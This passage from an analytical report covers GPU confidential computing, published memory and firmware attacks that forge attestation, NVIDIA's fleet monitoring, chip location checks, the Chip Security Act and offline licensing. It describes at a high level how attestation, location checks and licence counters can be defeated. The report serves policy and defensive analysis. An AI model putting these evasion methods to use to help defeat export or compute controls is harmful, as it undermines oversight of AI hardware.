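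The essay also quotes a former Google engineer who helped build the company's system. She thinks the purpose of confidential computing is to make it too expensive to force a cloud company to hand over customer data, and considers it a mistake to treat the technology as a way to free customers from having to trust the host. The purpose she describes is a much weaker promise than most marketing makes, but it fits the record of attacks better.

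### What remains visible between the processor and the GPU

Gu and colleagues also tested whether data stays protected as it moves between the virtual machine and the GPU. They found six types of path and recorded the traffic on them.

| Path | What it carries | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the system processor | Management requests and replies | Contents encrypted, but message headers and queue positions open to reading and change |
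| Transfers through the system processor | Small blocks of data | Contents protected; timing reveals which transfers are large |
| Memory faults | Error reports from the GPU | Contents protected; a counter shows when a fault occurs |
| Shared address space | Instructions for moving memory between processor and GPU | Most of it protected; the queue that sets up the channel is open |
| Memory erasure | Orders to wipe freed memory | Signed but not encrypted; the completion signal is open to change |
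| CUDA programs | Model weights, user data and program code | Unknown, because the software is closed |

None of these leaks exposes model weights. An operator could infer some of what the GPU was doing by watching the open headers. It might also make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder management commands by changing the queue positions, but it could not write new ones. In the erasure path, a false completion signal could cause the driver to treat the memory wipe as finished when it was not.

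These weaknesses are modest, and the researchers reported them to NVIDIA with suggested repairs, chiefly encrypting the headers as well. The larger gap is in the last row, which covers the path that carries the weights. The researchers could confirm little about that path beyond the fact that CUDA fetches encryption keys.

When a model needs several GPUs, the links between them give the operator another path to its data. On Hopper systems, NVIDIA's multi-GPU mode encrypts traffic to the host but leaves the traffic between GPUs unencrypted, because encryption would have slowed the traffic between GPUs. The tenant gets the whole group of GPUs and treats the links between them as private. Blackwell encrypts those links, and the operator can divide a B300 server into protected groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs for different tenants.

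The operator sets up these groups using a program called the Fabric Manager, which it runs on the host. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that a tenant can check whether the GPUs are in the right mode and whether the links work. But the attestation evidence does not include the Fabric Manager, its settings or the routes it has programmed into the switches, so the tenant has to trust the operator about these.

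### The physical attacks of late 2025

In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks on the memory of confidential virtual machines and similar protected programs. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot.

All three exploit a compromise in how server processors encrypt memory. Intel's earlier protected memory on PCs used encryption that changed with every write, but it covered at most 512 megabytes. To protect up to a terabyte on servers, Intel adopted a simpler method, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. AMD's method does the same. Someone watching the memory connection cannot decrypt the data directly but can recognise when a value repeats and sometimes work out a secret from the pattern.

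| Attack | Memory type | Protection it broke | Equipment cost | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, September 2025 | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 | Stole a key that signs attestation reports |
| Battering RAM, October 2025 | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Redirected protected addresses to read or replay memory |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Stole Intel attestation keys, and other signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |

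SGX, Intel's older technology, protects single programs instead of whole virtual machines. Researchers at KU Leuven built the Battering RAM device with colleagues in Birmingham. According to The Hacker News (2025), Battering RAM affects all systems with DDR4, an older type of memory, especially those that run confidential workloads in public clouds. TEE.fail was more serious for new AI servers, which use DDR5.

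Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that they built equipment for this kind of attack from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. They say earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the host's operating system. Estimates of the time needed range from three minutes to about 15. An outsider would find it hard to meet these conditions in a guarded data centre, but the operator already meets them, and a technician working with a system administrator might too.

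The researchers stole an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign a report for a virtual machine with no protection, and the report would pass verification.

This also undermined attestation for GPUs, although nobody broke into one. Chuang and colleagues attacked dstack, Phala Network's software for running protected applications. They presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a GPU in another computer as their own, and passed NVIDIA's check while running a language-model application without any protection. The GPU's report proves only that a genuine GPU exists somewhere. The tenant relies on the confidential virtual machine to confirm that this GPU is doing the work, and a forged virtual machine can confirm this falsely. A developer who released model weights after both checks had passed could be sending them to an ordinary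 server, where the operator could read them.

The attack does not read the GPU's own memory, which is in the same package as the chip and has no slot for an interposer. Gu and colleagues think an attacker could open the package and probe the memory, but would probably destroy the chip in doing so. NVIDIA's threat model excludes such attacks.

### The vendors' reply

Intel (2025) said that its memory encryption is not designed to stop attacks like WireTap and Battering RAM, citing a 2021 paper in which it had said the same. It did not plan to list the flaws in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Intel did offer a partial remedy, an optional integrity check on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors that gives extra protection against the kind of address redirection Battering RAM used. AMD also considers interposers out of scope and planned no firmware updates.

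The security writer Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is the very threat these products are supposed to address. Both positions have some basis. Intel had documented that physical attacks were out of scope, and customers of a large cloud may be content to rely on its guards. But confidential computing is sold mainly on the claim that customers need not trust the operator, who has the best physical access of anyone. If physical attacks are excluded, the technology protects a tenant from the operator's software and most of its staff, but not from an operator willing to open the server.

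Existing chips will keep this weakness. Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that it cannot change the encryption circuit with an update, and as of 2026 Sakurai considers waiting for a hardware fix unrealistic.

### New attacks in 2026

In September 2026 a new interposer made physical attacks cheaper and harder to notice. Earlier DDR5 equipment was bulky, could only observe memory traffic, and required the attacker to slow the memory down. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, built a small board that works at full speed and can be installed in minutes. The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* puts its cost at under $200.

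DDRop is an attack that drops selected writes to memory, so the processor later reads old data as if it were current. The old data still decrypts correctly, and the processors do not check whether it is the latest version. The attack interferes with protected virtual machines on Intel and AMD processors. On Intel TDX, the researchers used it to switch a virtual machine into debug mode and forge attestation reports.

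Several other attacks in 2026 needed no physical access, so the vendors could not call them out of scope for requiring it. Most of the prominent ones affected AMD.

In January, researchers at the CISPA research centre in Germany disclosed StackWarp, which let a malicious host run its own code inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD processors from the first Zen generation to the fifth. *Fabricked* (2026) attacked the table that records which virtual machine owns each block of memory. The AMD Secure Processor writes this table when the server starts. The attack rerouted those writes inside the server's processor so that they never arrived, which left the table empty and the memory open to the hypervisor. It also forged attestation reports.

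*Mior* (2026), from a team at ETH Zurich, achieved much the same result in a different way. It redirects the Secure Processor's reads and writes to a device that the attacker controls, so the start-up checks pass although the real table is still missing. The host can then read and change the virtual machine's memory or forge its report. *SKYFALL*, which became public in the same week of November, recovers pieces of a virtual machine's data that remain in the processor's fast internal memory.

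Mior requires control of the server's BIOS as well as its hypervisor. An operator controls both, and an intruder in the BMC could gain control of them. AMD can fix Skyfall and Mior, but not the interposer attacks. According to The Hacker News, AMD lists updates for both flaws dated 12 August, but planned to give server makers the full platform firmware only in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior. A tenant who doubts that the operator has installed an update can require a minimum firmware version in the attestation report.

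That requirement may not help on AMD's Milan processors, the server generation from 2021. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only way to extract the root secret from which a Milan chip derives its attestation keys. The researchers began with a flaw in old firmware and used the server's BMC to write to its flash chip. Each firmware version has a different attestation key, so someone with the root secret can compute the key for the newest version and make an outdated machine appear fully patched.

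Intel's TDX has also had flaws, and Gu and colleagues cite four studies of them from 2023 to 2026. Researchers carried out these attacks in laboratories, and none of the published accounts describes a cloud operator using them on a customer. But the attacks show that an operator with enough skill has repeatedly had some way past the protection, at least until the next update.

### Proving whose machine it is

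The chips cannot resist an interposer, so several projects try to prove that a machine belongs to an organisation with good physical security. With Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement, the owner signs a certificate containing the processor's unique number, and the tenant compares that number with the one in the attestation evidence. AMD can issue cloud companies special attestation keys, which show that a report came from that company's machines. Sakurai's system, TEE Anchor, lets any organisation issue ownership certificates for Intel, AMD and Arm processors, and adds about five milliseconds to a check.

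These methods would stop an attacker with a modified server in a basement from posing as a large cloud, but they would not protect a tenant from the cloud company itself. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's machines, so the tenant must still trust the operator, but now has proof of which operator it is.

SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden, which found that a customer could verify a genuine server and then unknowingly send encrypted data to a different, compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected systems including the one behind Meta's AI features in WhatsApp. Also checking the server owner's certificate could reduce the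 risk, because the connection could then be diverted only to another machine with the same owner.

### What the protection costs in speed

Despite these limits, a tenant may still want confidential computing because it makes spying much harder for most people with access to a server. Slower performance was long an argument against it. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) measured an average slowdown of less than 9 per cent when language models answered requests on single Hopper GPUs, and almost none for the largest model tested.

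Asad and Grunseid published the most detailed figures for Blackwell in June 2026. They ran the same work on eight B200 GPUs with protection on and off.

| Work | Slowdown with protection on |
|---|---|
| Answering requests on one GPU, with adapted software | Under 1% in most tests |
| Answering requests on one GPU, with standard software | 34 to 39% |
| Long answers (2,048 tokens) on eight GPUs | About 3% |
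| Short answers (256 tokens) on eight GPUs | About 14% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10 to 13%; 24% in one low-precision test |

With confidential computing on, the GPU does arithmetic almost as fast as it does without it. The delay comes from encrypting commands from the host and traffic between GPUs. Standard software adds to the delay by waiting for each piece of text to return from the GPU before starting on the next. The adapted version avoids this wait. Reading a long prompt requires a lot of traffic between GPUs, while writing the answer requires little, so the slowdown is proportionally smaller for longer answers. Training constantly exchanges data between GPUs, so it cannot avoid the encryption delay.

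Both groups have a commercial interest in good results. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, and several of Zhu's co-authors work at Phala Network, which builds services on this technology. NVIDIA, which also has an interest, reports similar figures for answering requests. The large gap reported between standard and adapted software is somewhat reassuring, since a company that wanted only flattering numbers would have left it out.

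The tests covered one server at a time, whereas developers train the largest models on thousands of servers. Those servers normally pass data directly between GPU memory and the network cards. On the system that Asad and Grunseid tested, confidential-computing mode blocks this direct path, so the data has to go through the host's processor and its slower encrypted channel. They did not measure the effect, and they expect the direct path to work again once GPUs and network cards can join the protected virtual machine directly. Linux gained the first part of the necessary support in February 2026, but their system did not yet have it.

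## Vendor monitoring and checks on where chips are

A signed attestation report identifies a GPU and its firmware but doesn't show where the GPU is. The US government restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but unlike most customers, it often has no other way of knowing where the chips are.

NVIDIA long played down smuggling. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing NVIDIA chips (*The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, 2026). By then NVIDIA had announced that it would require some customers to run monitoring software, and Congress was close to passing a law on location checks.

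### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Operators who use Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA's monitoring software, install a small program, called an agent, on each host. The agent collects data about the machine and sends it to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs, where the operator can view all its GPUs on a dashboard. Unlike a BMC or a GPU's firmware, the agent is ordinary software that works only while the host's operating system is running.

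The agent uses less than 100 megabytes of memory and under 1 per cent of the processor's time, according to NVIDIA (2026). It records how busy each GPU is, along with its power draw, temperature, clock speed, memory use and errors. It also monitors the host's processor, disks and network traffic, as well as NVIDIA's driver and the CUDA software.

Although these readings do not include model weights or users' data, anyone with the power records of a whole data centre could often tell when a developer was training a model and roughly how large the job was. Training keeps many GPUs near full power for weeks, while a chatbot's load rises and falls with its users' daily routines.

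The agent also sends each GPU's signed evidence to NVIDIA's attestation service once a day, or on request, for an integrity check. Fleet Intelligence offers this check only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. It collects telemetry from the older Hopper chips, but no signed evidence. This is a gap because US smuggling prosecutions have involved Hopper chips.

NVIDIA describes the agent as read-only, meaning it cannot change host or GPU settings. Operators can check this claim because NVIDIA has published the agent's source code. They can also write sample output to a local file to see what the agent collects, or use an offline mode that saves its data locally. A later version could do more, but operators would have to install it and could read the new code first.

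Outsiders cannot inspect the cloud service in the same way. NVIDIA continuously gathers anonymous data about faults from all its users' machines so that it can learn to predict failures. An intruder in the service might find its inventory more useful than its temperature readings, because a list of servers with outdated drivers or firmware shows which ones to attack.

### From an option to a requirement

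NVIDIA at first presented the service as optional, calling it "opt-in" and "customer-installed" in December 2025. It also said that its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. It had a commercial reason to stress this, because China had summoned its representatives that summer over alleged security risks in its H20 chips, according to Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025).

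NVIDIA made the service generally available in May 2026, after trials with customers including the cloud companies Lambda and IREN. It still promoted the service mainly as a way to find failing or idle GPUs, and offered it free to owners, operators and cloud tenants.

Smuggling led NVIDIA to change the purpose of Fleet Intelligence. On 6 November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region now had to register with the service to become official NVIDIA partners. On 30 November, NVIDIA said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use it, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). NVIDIA now described it as a tool for verifying the location and identity of customers' products, and said it would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery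 to check that the chips were still there.

At the time of the announcement, the service monitored more than 100,000 GPUs. NVIDIA sells millions of data-centre GPUs a year, so this was a small share of those in use.

The requirement leaves customers with much less choice than NVIDIA's first announcement implied. A neocloud can still refuse to install the agent, but it may then lose access to the chips its business depends on. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a US server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt the tool if that helped it get approval for GPUs. Because NVIDIA decides who gets new chips, it can obtain telemetry from reluctant customers without using its signing keys or changing any firmware.

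On a bare-metal server, the neocloud's tenant controls the operating system and can remove the agent. The neocloud would have to forbid this by contract and watch for machines that stop reporting.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

Looking up a server's internet address is the simplest way to locate it, but this is unreliable because anyone can route a connection through another country. Signal delay is harder to fake, because no signal travels faster than light.

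A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key, as in attestation, and sends it back. The landmark measures the round-trip time, t. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip is at most ct/2 away, where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second.

A reply that arrives within 1 millisecond of the request comes from at most 150 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. Light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre, which reduces the distance to about 100 kilometres.

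| Reply time | Greatest distance at light speed | Greatest distance through fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 150 km | 100 km |
| 5 ms | 750 km | 500 km |
| 13 ms | 1,950 km | 1,300 km |
| 20 ms | 3,000 km | 2,000 km |

The fibre column gives the more realistic estimate, but only the light-speed column gives a guarantee. Radio signals travel through air at almost the speed of light, so a smuggler with a chain of microwave towers could beat a limit based on fibre.

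If a landmark in Singapore gets a correctly signed reply in 5 milliseconds, whoever holds the key is within 750 kilometres. The nearest large part of China, the island of Hainan, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. One message is therefore enough to rule out mainland China. It isn't enough to determine which country the chip is in, because the 750-kilometre circle around Singapore also covers all of peninsular Malaysia and much of Sumatra.

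Additional landmarks narrow the area, since the chip has to be inside every circle. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by an advocacy group, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, puts the method's accuracy at about 50 miles (80 kilometres). To guarantee that distance with a single landmark, the reply would have to arrive within about half a millisecond, including the time the chip takes to sign it. That requires a landmark near every data centre and a very fast signature. Guaranteeing that the chip is not in China requires far fewer landmarks.

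The Action Fund says that prototypes of the method already work on H100s. Reuters reported in May 2025 that Google tracks the location of its own AI chips for security, citing two people who knew its operations. However, Google owns those chips and the buildings they are in, so its tracking does not have to work against an owner who wants to hide where the chips are. In December 2025 Reuters quoted an NVIDIA official as saying that the company's planned monitoring software would estimate a chip's location from the delay in reaching NVIDIA's servers. NVIDIA does not mention such a measurement in its description of the released service.

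### Ways around the check

A relay can make a chip seem farther away than it is but not nearer, because the landmark times the whole journey. If a smuggler used a relay in Singapore to forward the landmark's message to a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, the signed answer would take at least 17 milliseconds to come back.

Slow networks cause the opposite problem by making an honest owner look suspicious. A chip in Singapore behind a congested connection might take 20 milliseconds to reply. The test could then place it only within 3,000 kilometres of the landmark, an area that includes southern China. The landmark can repeat the test many times and use only the fastest reply, because one quick reply is enough to limit how far away the chip can be. If every reply is slow, the test cannot confirm the chip's location, but it has not shown that anyone moved the chip.

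Signing time enlarges the circle, as a slow network does. If a chip takes 10 milliseconds to sign, the circle grows by 1,500 kilometres. The landmark could subtract the usual signing time, but a cheat who had copied the key to a faster processor could then use the time saved on signing to hide extra distance.

Copying a chip's private key defeats the method completely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls protecting this key the main security issue for this kind of check. With the key, a cheap computer in Singapore could answer every message on behalf of a GPU in China. The memory attacks of 2025 extracted such keys from Intel processors but not from an NVIDIA GPU. Each GPU has its own key, so a smuggler would have to repeat the extraction for every chip. That might still be profitable for a server worth several hundred thousand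 dollars.

The easiest way to avoid the test is to keep the chip offline. A GPU in a crate cannot reply, and neither can one in an air-gapped data centre, which has no connection to the internet. Many chips that don't reply are legal, such as spares and those in servers waiting for power or in secure government facilities. A missing reply is useful evidence only if somebody has a list of every chip sold and can make owners account for the chips that don't reply.

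Another weakness of Fleet Intelligence is that its agent installs and uninstalls like any other Linux program. A smuggler could delete it, or change its open-source code to report false temperatures and a false location. The GPU's signed evidence would be much harder to fake. NVIDIA could make a check harder to remove by putting it in signed firmware, but an owner could still avoid it by keeping the chip offline, unless the firmware also stopped the chip from working when a check failed.

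Physical inspection avoids most of these problems. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors who count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to check that the chips stay there. Governments could start this immediately with existing chips, but the inspectors need permission to enter, and somebody has to pay for visits to data centres around the world. Remote checks could help inspectors choose which sites to visit.

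### Trackers hidden in shipments

Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had also used a much simpler method, secretly putting tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers that they thought were likely to be diverted to China. Two people with direct knowledge described the practice. Five others in the server business said they knew of trackers in shipments from Dell and Supermicro that contained chips from NVIDIA and AMD.

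The trackers were usually in the packaging, and some were about the size of a smartphone. In one 2024 case, a shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones hidden in the packaging and inside the servers. Dell said it was not aware of any such government programme. Reuters did not name its sources, but the number of people and the detail of their accounts make the report credible.

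A hidden tracker works without the chip's key, the operator's network or the buyer's consent. But it locates only the box or server it is attached to, so it is no use once someone finds it or moves the GPUs to another machine. According to Reuters, resellers had learned to look for trackers. Investigators used them only on selected shipments, an approach that suits building a case against a suspected smuggler but not monitoring millions of chips.

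### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make location checks a condition of exporting advanced AI chips from the United States. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025. Eight House members from both parties introduced their version on 15 May, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026. It would order the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad, to reliably verify whether they have been diverted. Commerce could choose among several kinds of mechanism and would need to require only one.

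- Inspections are periodic audits or inventories at the customer's approved site.
- Attestations, in the sense used in this debate, are statements by a company that it still controls the chips. They are not the signed reports that a GPU produces.
- Pings are location checks over a network, such as the delay test. *MIT Technology Review* described this as the bill's toughest option, in which a GPU would have to signal its location when it comes online.

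The committee's version of the bill gave Commerce much more time than the original did, according to a comparison in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026).

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Require a mechanism on exported chips | 180 days after enactment | One year |
| Set up reporting of diversion and tampering | 180 days | One year |
| Finish a study of stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years |
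| Require stronger mechanisms | Commerce "shall" do so if they are appropriate | Commerce "may" do so, within two years of the study |

If the president signed the March version in December 2026, the latest start dates would be December 2027 for the first checks and late 2030 for stronger ones. Commerce could act sooner.

Rehman, who has no legal training, points out a practical flaw in the inspection option. The bill calls for "periodic" audits, and an operator who knows the date of an audit can bring chips back in time to be counted. Nuclear inspectors avoid this problem by making some visits at random or at short notice.

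The reporting rule may matter more than the choice of mechanism. The 2025 bill required exporters to notify the government when they had "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place or that someone had tampered with it. The March version requires a report whenever a mechanism still fails, after a reasonable time for repairs, to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. An offline or unresponsive GPU could therefore trigger a report without evidence of smuggling.

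Supporters point to a clause on kill switches. As the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes it, nobody may interpret the Act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing restricts a chip to a particular area. The clause prevents officials from using the Act to demand a kill switch, but it does not forbid a vendor to build one, so the Action Fund overstates the clause when it says that the bill bans such mechanisms.

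The bill's opponents emphasise a different part of the 2025 Senate version, which directed the Commerce and Defense departments to study ways "to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a US policy group, warned that this could lead to mandatory kill switches. The provision calls only for a study, and Congress could act on the findings or ignore them. But it shows that some of the bill's drafters were interested in more than tracking where chips are.

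### The bill's progress through Congress

Lawmakers attached the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In July 2026 it was due to be in a package of amendments to the Senate's version, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed it and the related chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). He led the hearing with Huang the same day.

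The final House text of the defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that it includes the Chip Security Act, a bill to block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and a bill on chipmaking equipment. As of 9 December 2026, Congress was on track to pass the defence bill within days, but the Chip Security Act was not yet law. Negotiators may have changed the terms that the committee approved in March.

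### The arguments over mandatory checks

The case for the bill depends on how much smuggling there is. The Action Fund cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024. That figure is the middle of a range from about 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Nobody knows the true number, but even the low end would be enough for a large AI data centre.

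Supporters also argue that checks could lead to more exports. If the government cannot tell where chips go, it has to choose between restricting sales to whole regions and tolerating smuggling. With reliable checks, it could approve sales to countries it would otherwise refuse. Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China* cites a June 2026 NBC News report on a letter making a similar argument, from six companies that track international shipments of sensitive technology. Such companies might gain business from the law.

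The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, says NVIDIA's technical staff told him the tracking was feasible. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this" in an interview with *MIT Technology Review*, summarised in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The staff never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's questions.

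Foster's account comes from one side of a political dispute, but it fits the public record. According to the Action Fund, NVIDIA had already said that software for verifying location was "technically feasible to develop". NVIDIA has since required some customers to use its own software as a condition of business. The association's objection is more convincing about reliability. NVIDIA could easily write a program that measures delay, but nobody has shown that such a program can monitor millions of chips without many false alarms, or that it can withstand owners who are trying to defeat it.

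Trade groups also object that many data centres are air-gapped and could not respond to a ping. The bill's other options largely address this objection, since the operator of an air-gapped site could accept inspections instead.

Some critics fear that the checks would make chips less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law points out that US and allied customers use the same chips as everyone else. An attacker who found a flaw in the location mechanism might learn where sensitive government or military servers are. If the mechanism could also disable chips, the attacker might be able to shut them down. The group compares the plan to the Clipper chip, a 1993 NSA encryption device with built-in government access. A researcher at AT&T found a serious design flaw in it the following year, and the project failed.

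The comparison with the Clipper chip fits some designs better than others. Clipper gave the government a way to read private messages, while a delay test only requires a GPU to sign a random number, as it already does for attestation. Such a test adds little that an attacker could exploit on the chip itself. The risk grows if someone collects the results. The March version would let Commerce keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip, which foreign intelligence services would have a strong interest in stealing. A mechanism that could alter or stop a chip would be even more dangerous, because an attacker who gained control of it could do the same.

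In *Chip Wall*, a note in a New York University law journal, Shao (2026) also argues against the bill's approach, while accepting that the bill may be well-intentioned.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law also objects that even an accurate location is little help in identifying who is using a chip. A server in Singapore could be part of Google's or Microsoft's regional cloud, or a Chinese shell company could be using it to train a model.

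### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A Chinese company could rent a GPU in Malaysia over the internet instead of smuggling one. The chip would pass every location check because it would never leave its approved site. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls within the Commerce Department, addressed this in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026.

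Under the rule's first main change, an exporter now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to certain foreign companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or in a group of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products.

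The requirement also applies to chips that have already been delivered. If a data centre later starts providing that much computing power to such a company, its owner or operator may need a licence, even though the chips have not moved. Centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight GPUs each. An operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work among several sites, because the rule adds together data centres that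 work as a linked whole.

The second change is that exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements, so a US cloud company can expand in Malaysia more easily than a local competitor. The executive at International Computer Concepts supported the aim but told Martin that honest customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance.

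The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the rule was written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for an export regulation. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so the rule's terms may change.

To comply, operators have to know who their customers are and who ultimately owns them. Fleet Intelligence can show NVIDIA that a GPU in Malaysia is genuine and running at full power, but not whether the company renting it has a parent in Shanghai. That information is in the operator's contracts and account records, but a customer can hide it by renting through a shell company or a reseller.

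## Switching chips off or limiting them from afar

A location check can show that a chip has disappeared, but it can't stop the chip from working. Some researchers have therefore proposed chips that stop or slow down unless a government or another outside party approves their use. People often call these functions kill switches, a term that covers four different arrangements.

### Four kinds of kill switch

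The most feared kind of off switch is one that a vendor hides in a chip's firmware or circuits. It stops the chip without warning when triggered, for example by a network message or a particular date.

An open disabling function works the same way, but the owner knows about it and accepts it. People use one when they lock a stolen phone from another device. A BMC's power-off command is similar, except that the operator normally controls it.

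With a renewable licence, the chip runs only while it has unexpired permission. Whoever issues the licences can stop the chip by doing nothing.

A supplier can refuse updates and support without any special function in the chip. The chip keeps running, but its flaws go unrepaired, and it may become unable to run newer software.

| Type | Hardware needed | Firmware needed | Network contact needed |
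|---|---|---|---|
| Secret function | None extra, or a hidden circuit | Hidden code signed by the vendor, unless a circuit does the work | A path for the trigger, unless it is a date |
| Open function | Usually none extra | A stop command and a check on who sent it | A connection at the moment of shutdown |
| Renewable licence | A unique chip number and, in some designs, memory the owner cannot reset | A usage counter and a signature check | None; the owner can deliver licences on a disk |
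| Refusal of updates | None | None | None |

A stop command is little use against smugglers, who can keep the chip offline. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) points out that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown location. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) concludes that an expiring licence is the only reliable remote off-switch, because the owner controls what information reaches the chip.

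### Offline licensing, step by step

Offline licensing uses renewable licences that work without an internet connection. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) designed a version that a vendor could add to existing chips, such as the H100, through a firmware update.

1. The company sends the chip's unique number to a regulator, by email if necessary.
2. The regulator writes a small file containing the chip's number, a licence number and an amount of permitted work, and signs it with a private key.
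3. The company loads the file. The chip's firmware checks the signature, the chip's number, and that the licence number is higher than any the chip has used before.
4. The chip permanently records the licence number and adds the permitted work to a counter.
5. The counter falls as the chip runs. At zero, the chip stops until it receives another licence.

Petrie's design measures work in clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor, and the sample licence allows 10¹⁵ of them. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly an H100's working speed, the licence would last 6.8 days. Every AI chip can count cycles, and the firmware doesn't have to determine what the chip is computing to use that count.

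Other versions slow the chip instead of stopping it. Ansari describes a scheme from RAND, a US research organisation, in which a GPU without a valid licence falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance. A week's work would then take almost two years, but the owner could still log in, save files and load a new licence.

### Protecting the counter

An owner who wants to cheat has physical access to the chip and plenty of time. Secure boot prevents the owner from installing firmware without the counter, and rollback protection blocks firmware from before the counter existed. Both depend on the vendor making no mistakes. If the vendor signs one release with a flaw in its licensing code, an owner could evade the limit indefinitely on any chip that can still install that release.

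The owner might also try to reuse a licence. The chip prevents this by recording used licences in memory that nobody can reset, such as fuses, but Petrie expects a chip to have only tens or hundreds of spare fuses. A chip with 100 spare fuses could accept one licence every 18 days over a five-year life. Restarts would use up the fuses faster, because the chip loses the rest of its current licence when the power goes off.

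Alternatively, the chip could generate a random number at each start and accept only a licence made for that number. It would then need no record of old licences, but the owner would have to contact the regulator after every power cut.

Physical attacks are harder to rule out. Petrie and Aarne (2025) warn in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that disturbing a chip's power supply at the right moment can make a signature check pass when it should fail. Petrie still considers the firmware version useful because doing this reliably to thousands of chips would be difficult.

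An owner who appeared to comply could also save up licences in case the regulator later stopped issuing them. The regulator could prevent this by issuing each new licence only after receiving a signed report that the chip had used the previous one.

Petrie estimated that developers could build a first version in three months and a sturdier one in six. The H100 seemed to have the necessary security features, but Petrie had to infer this from a short NVIDIA product description, which did not give the amount of spare secure memory.

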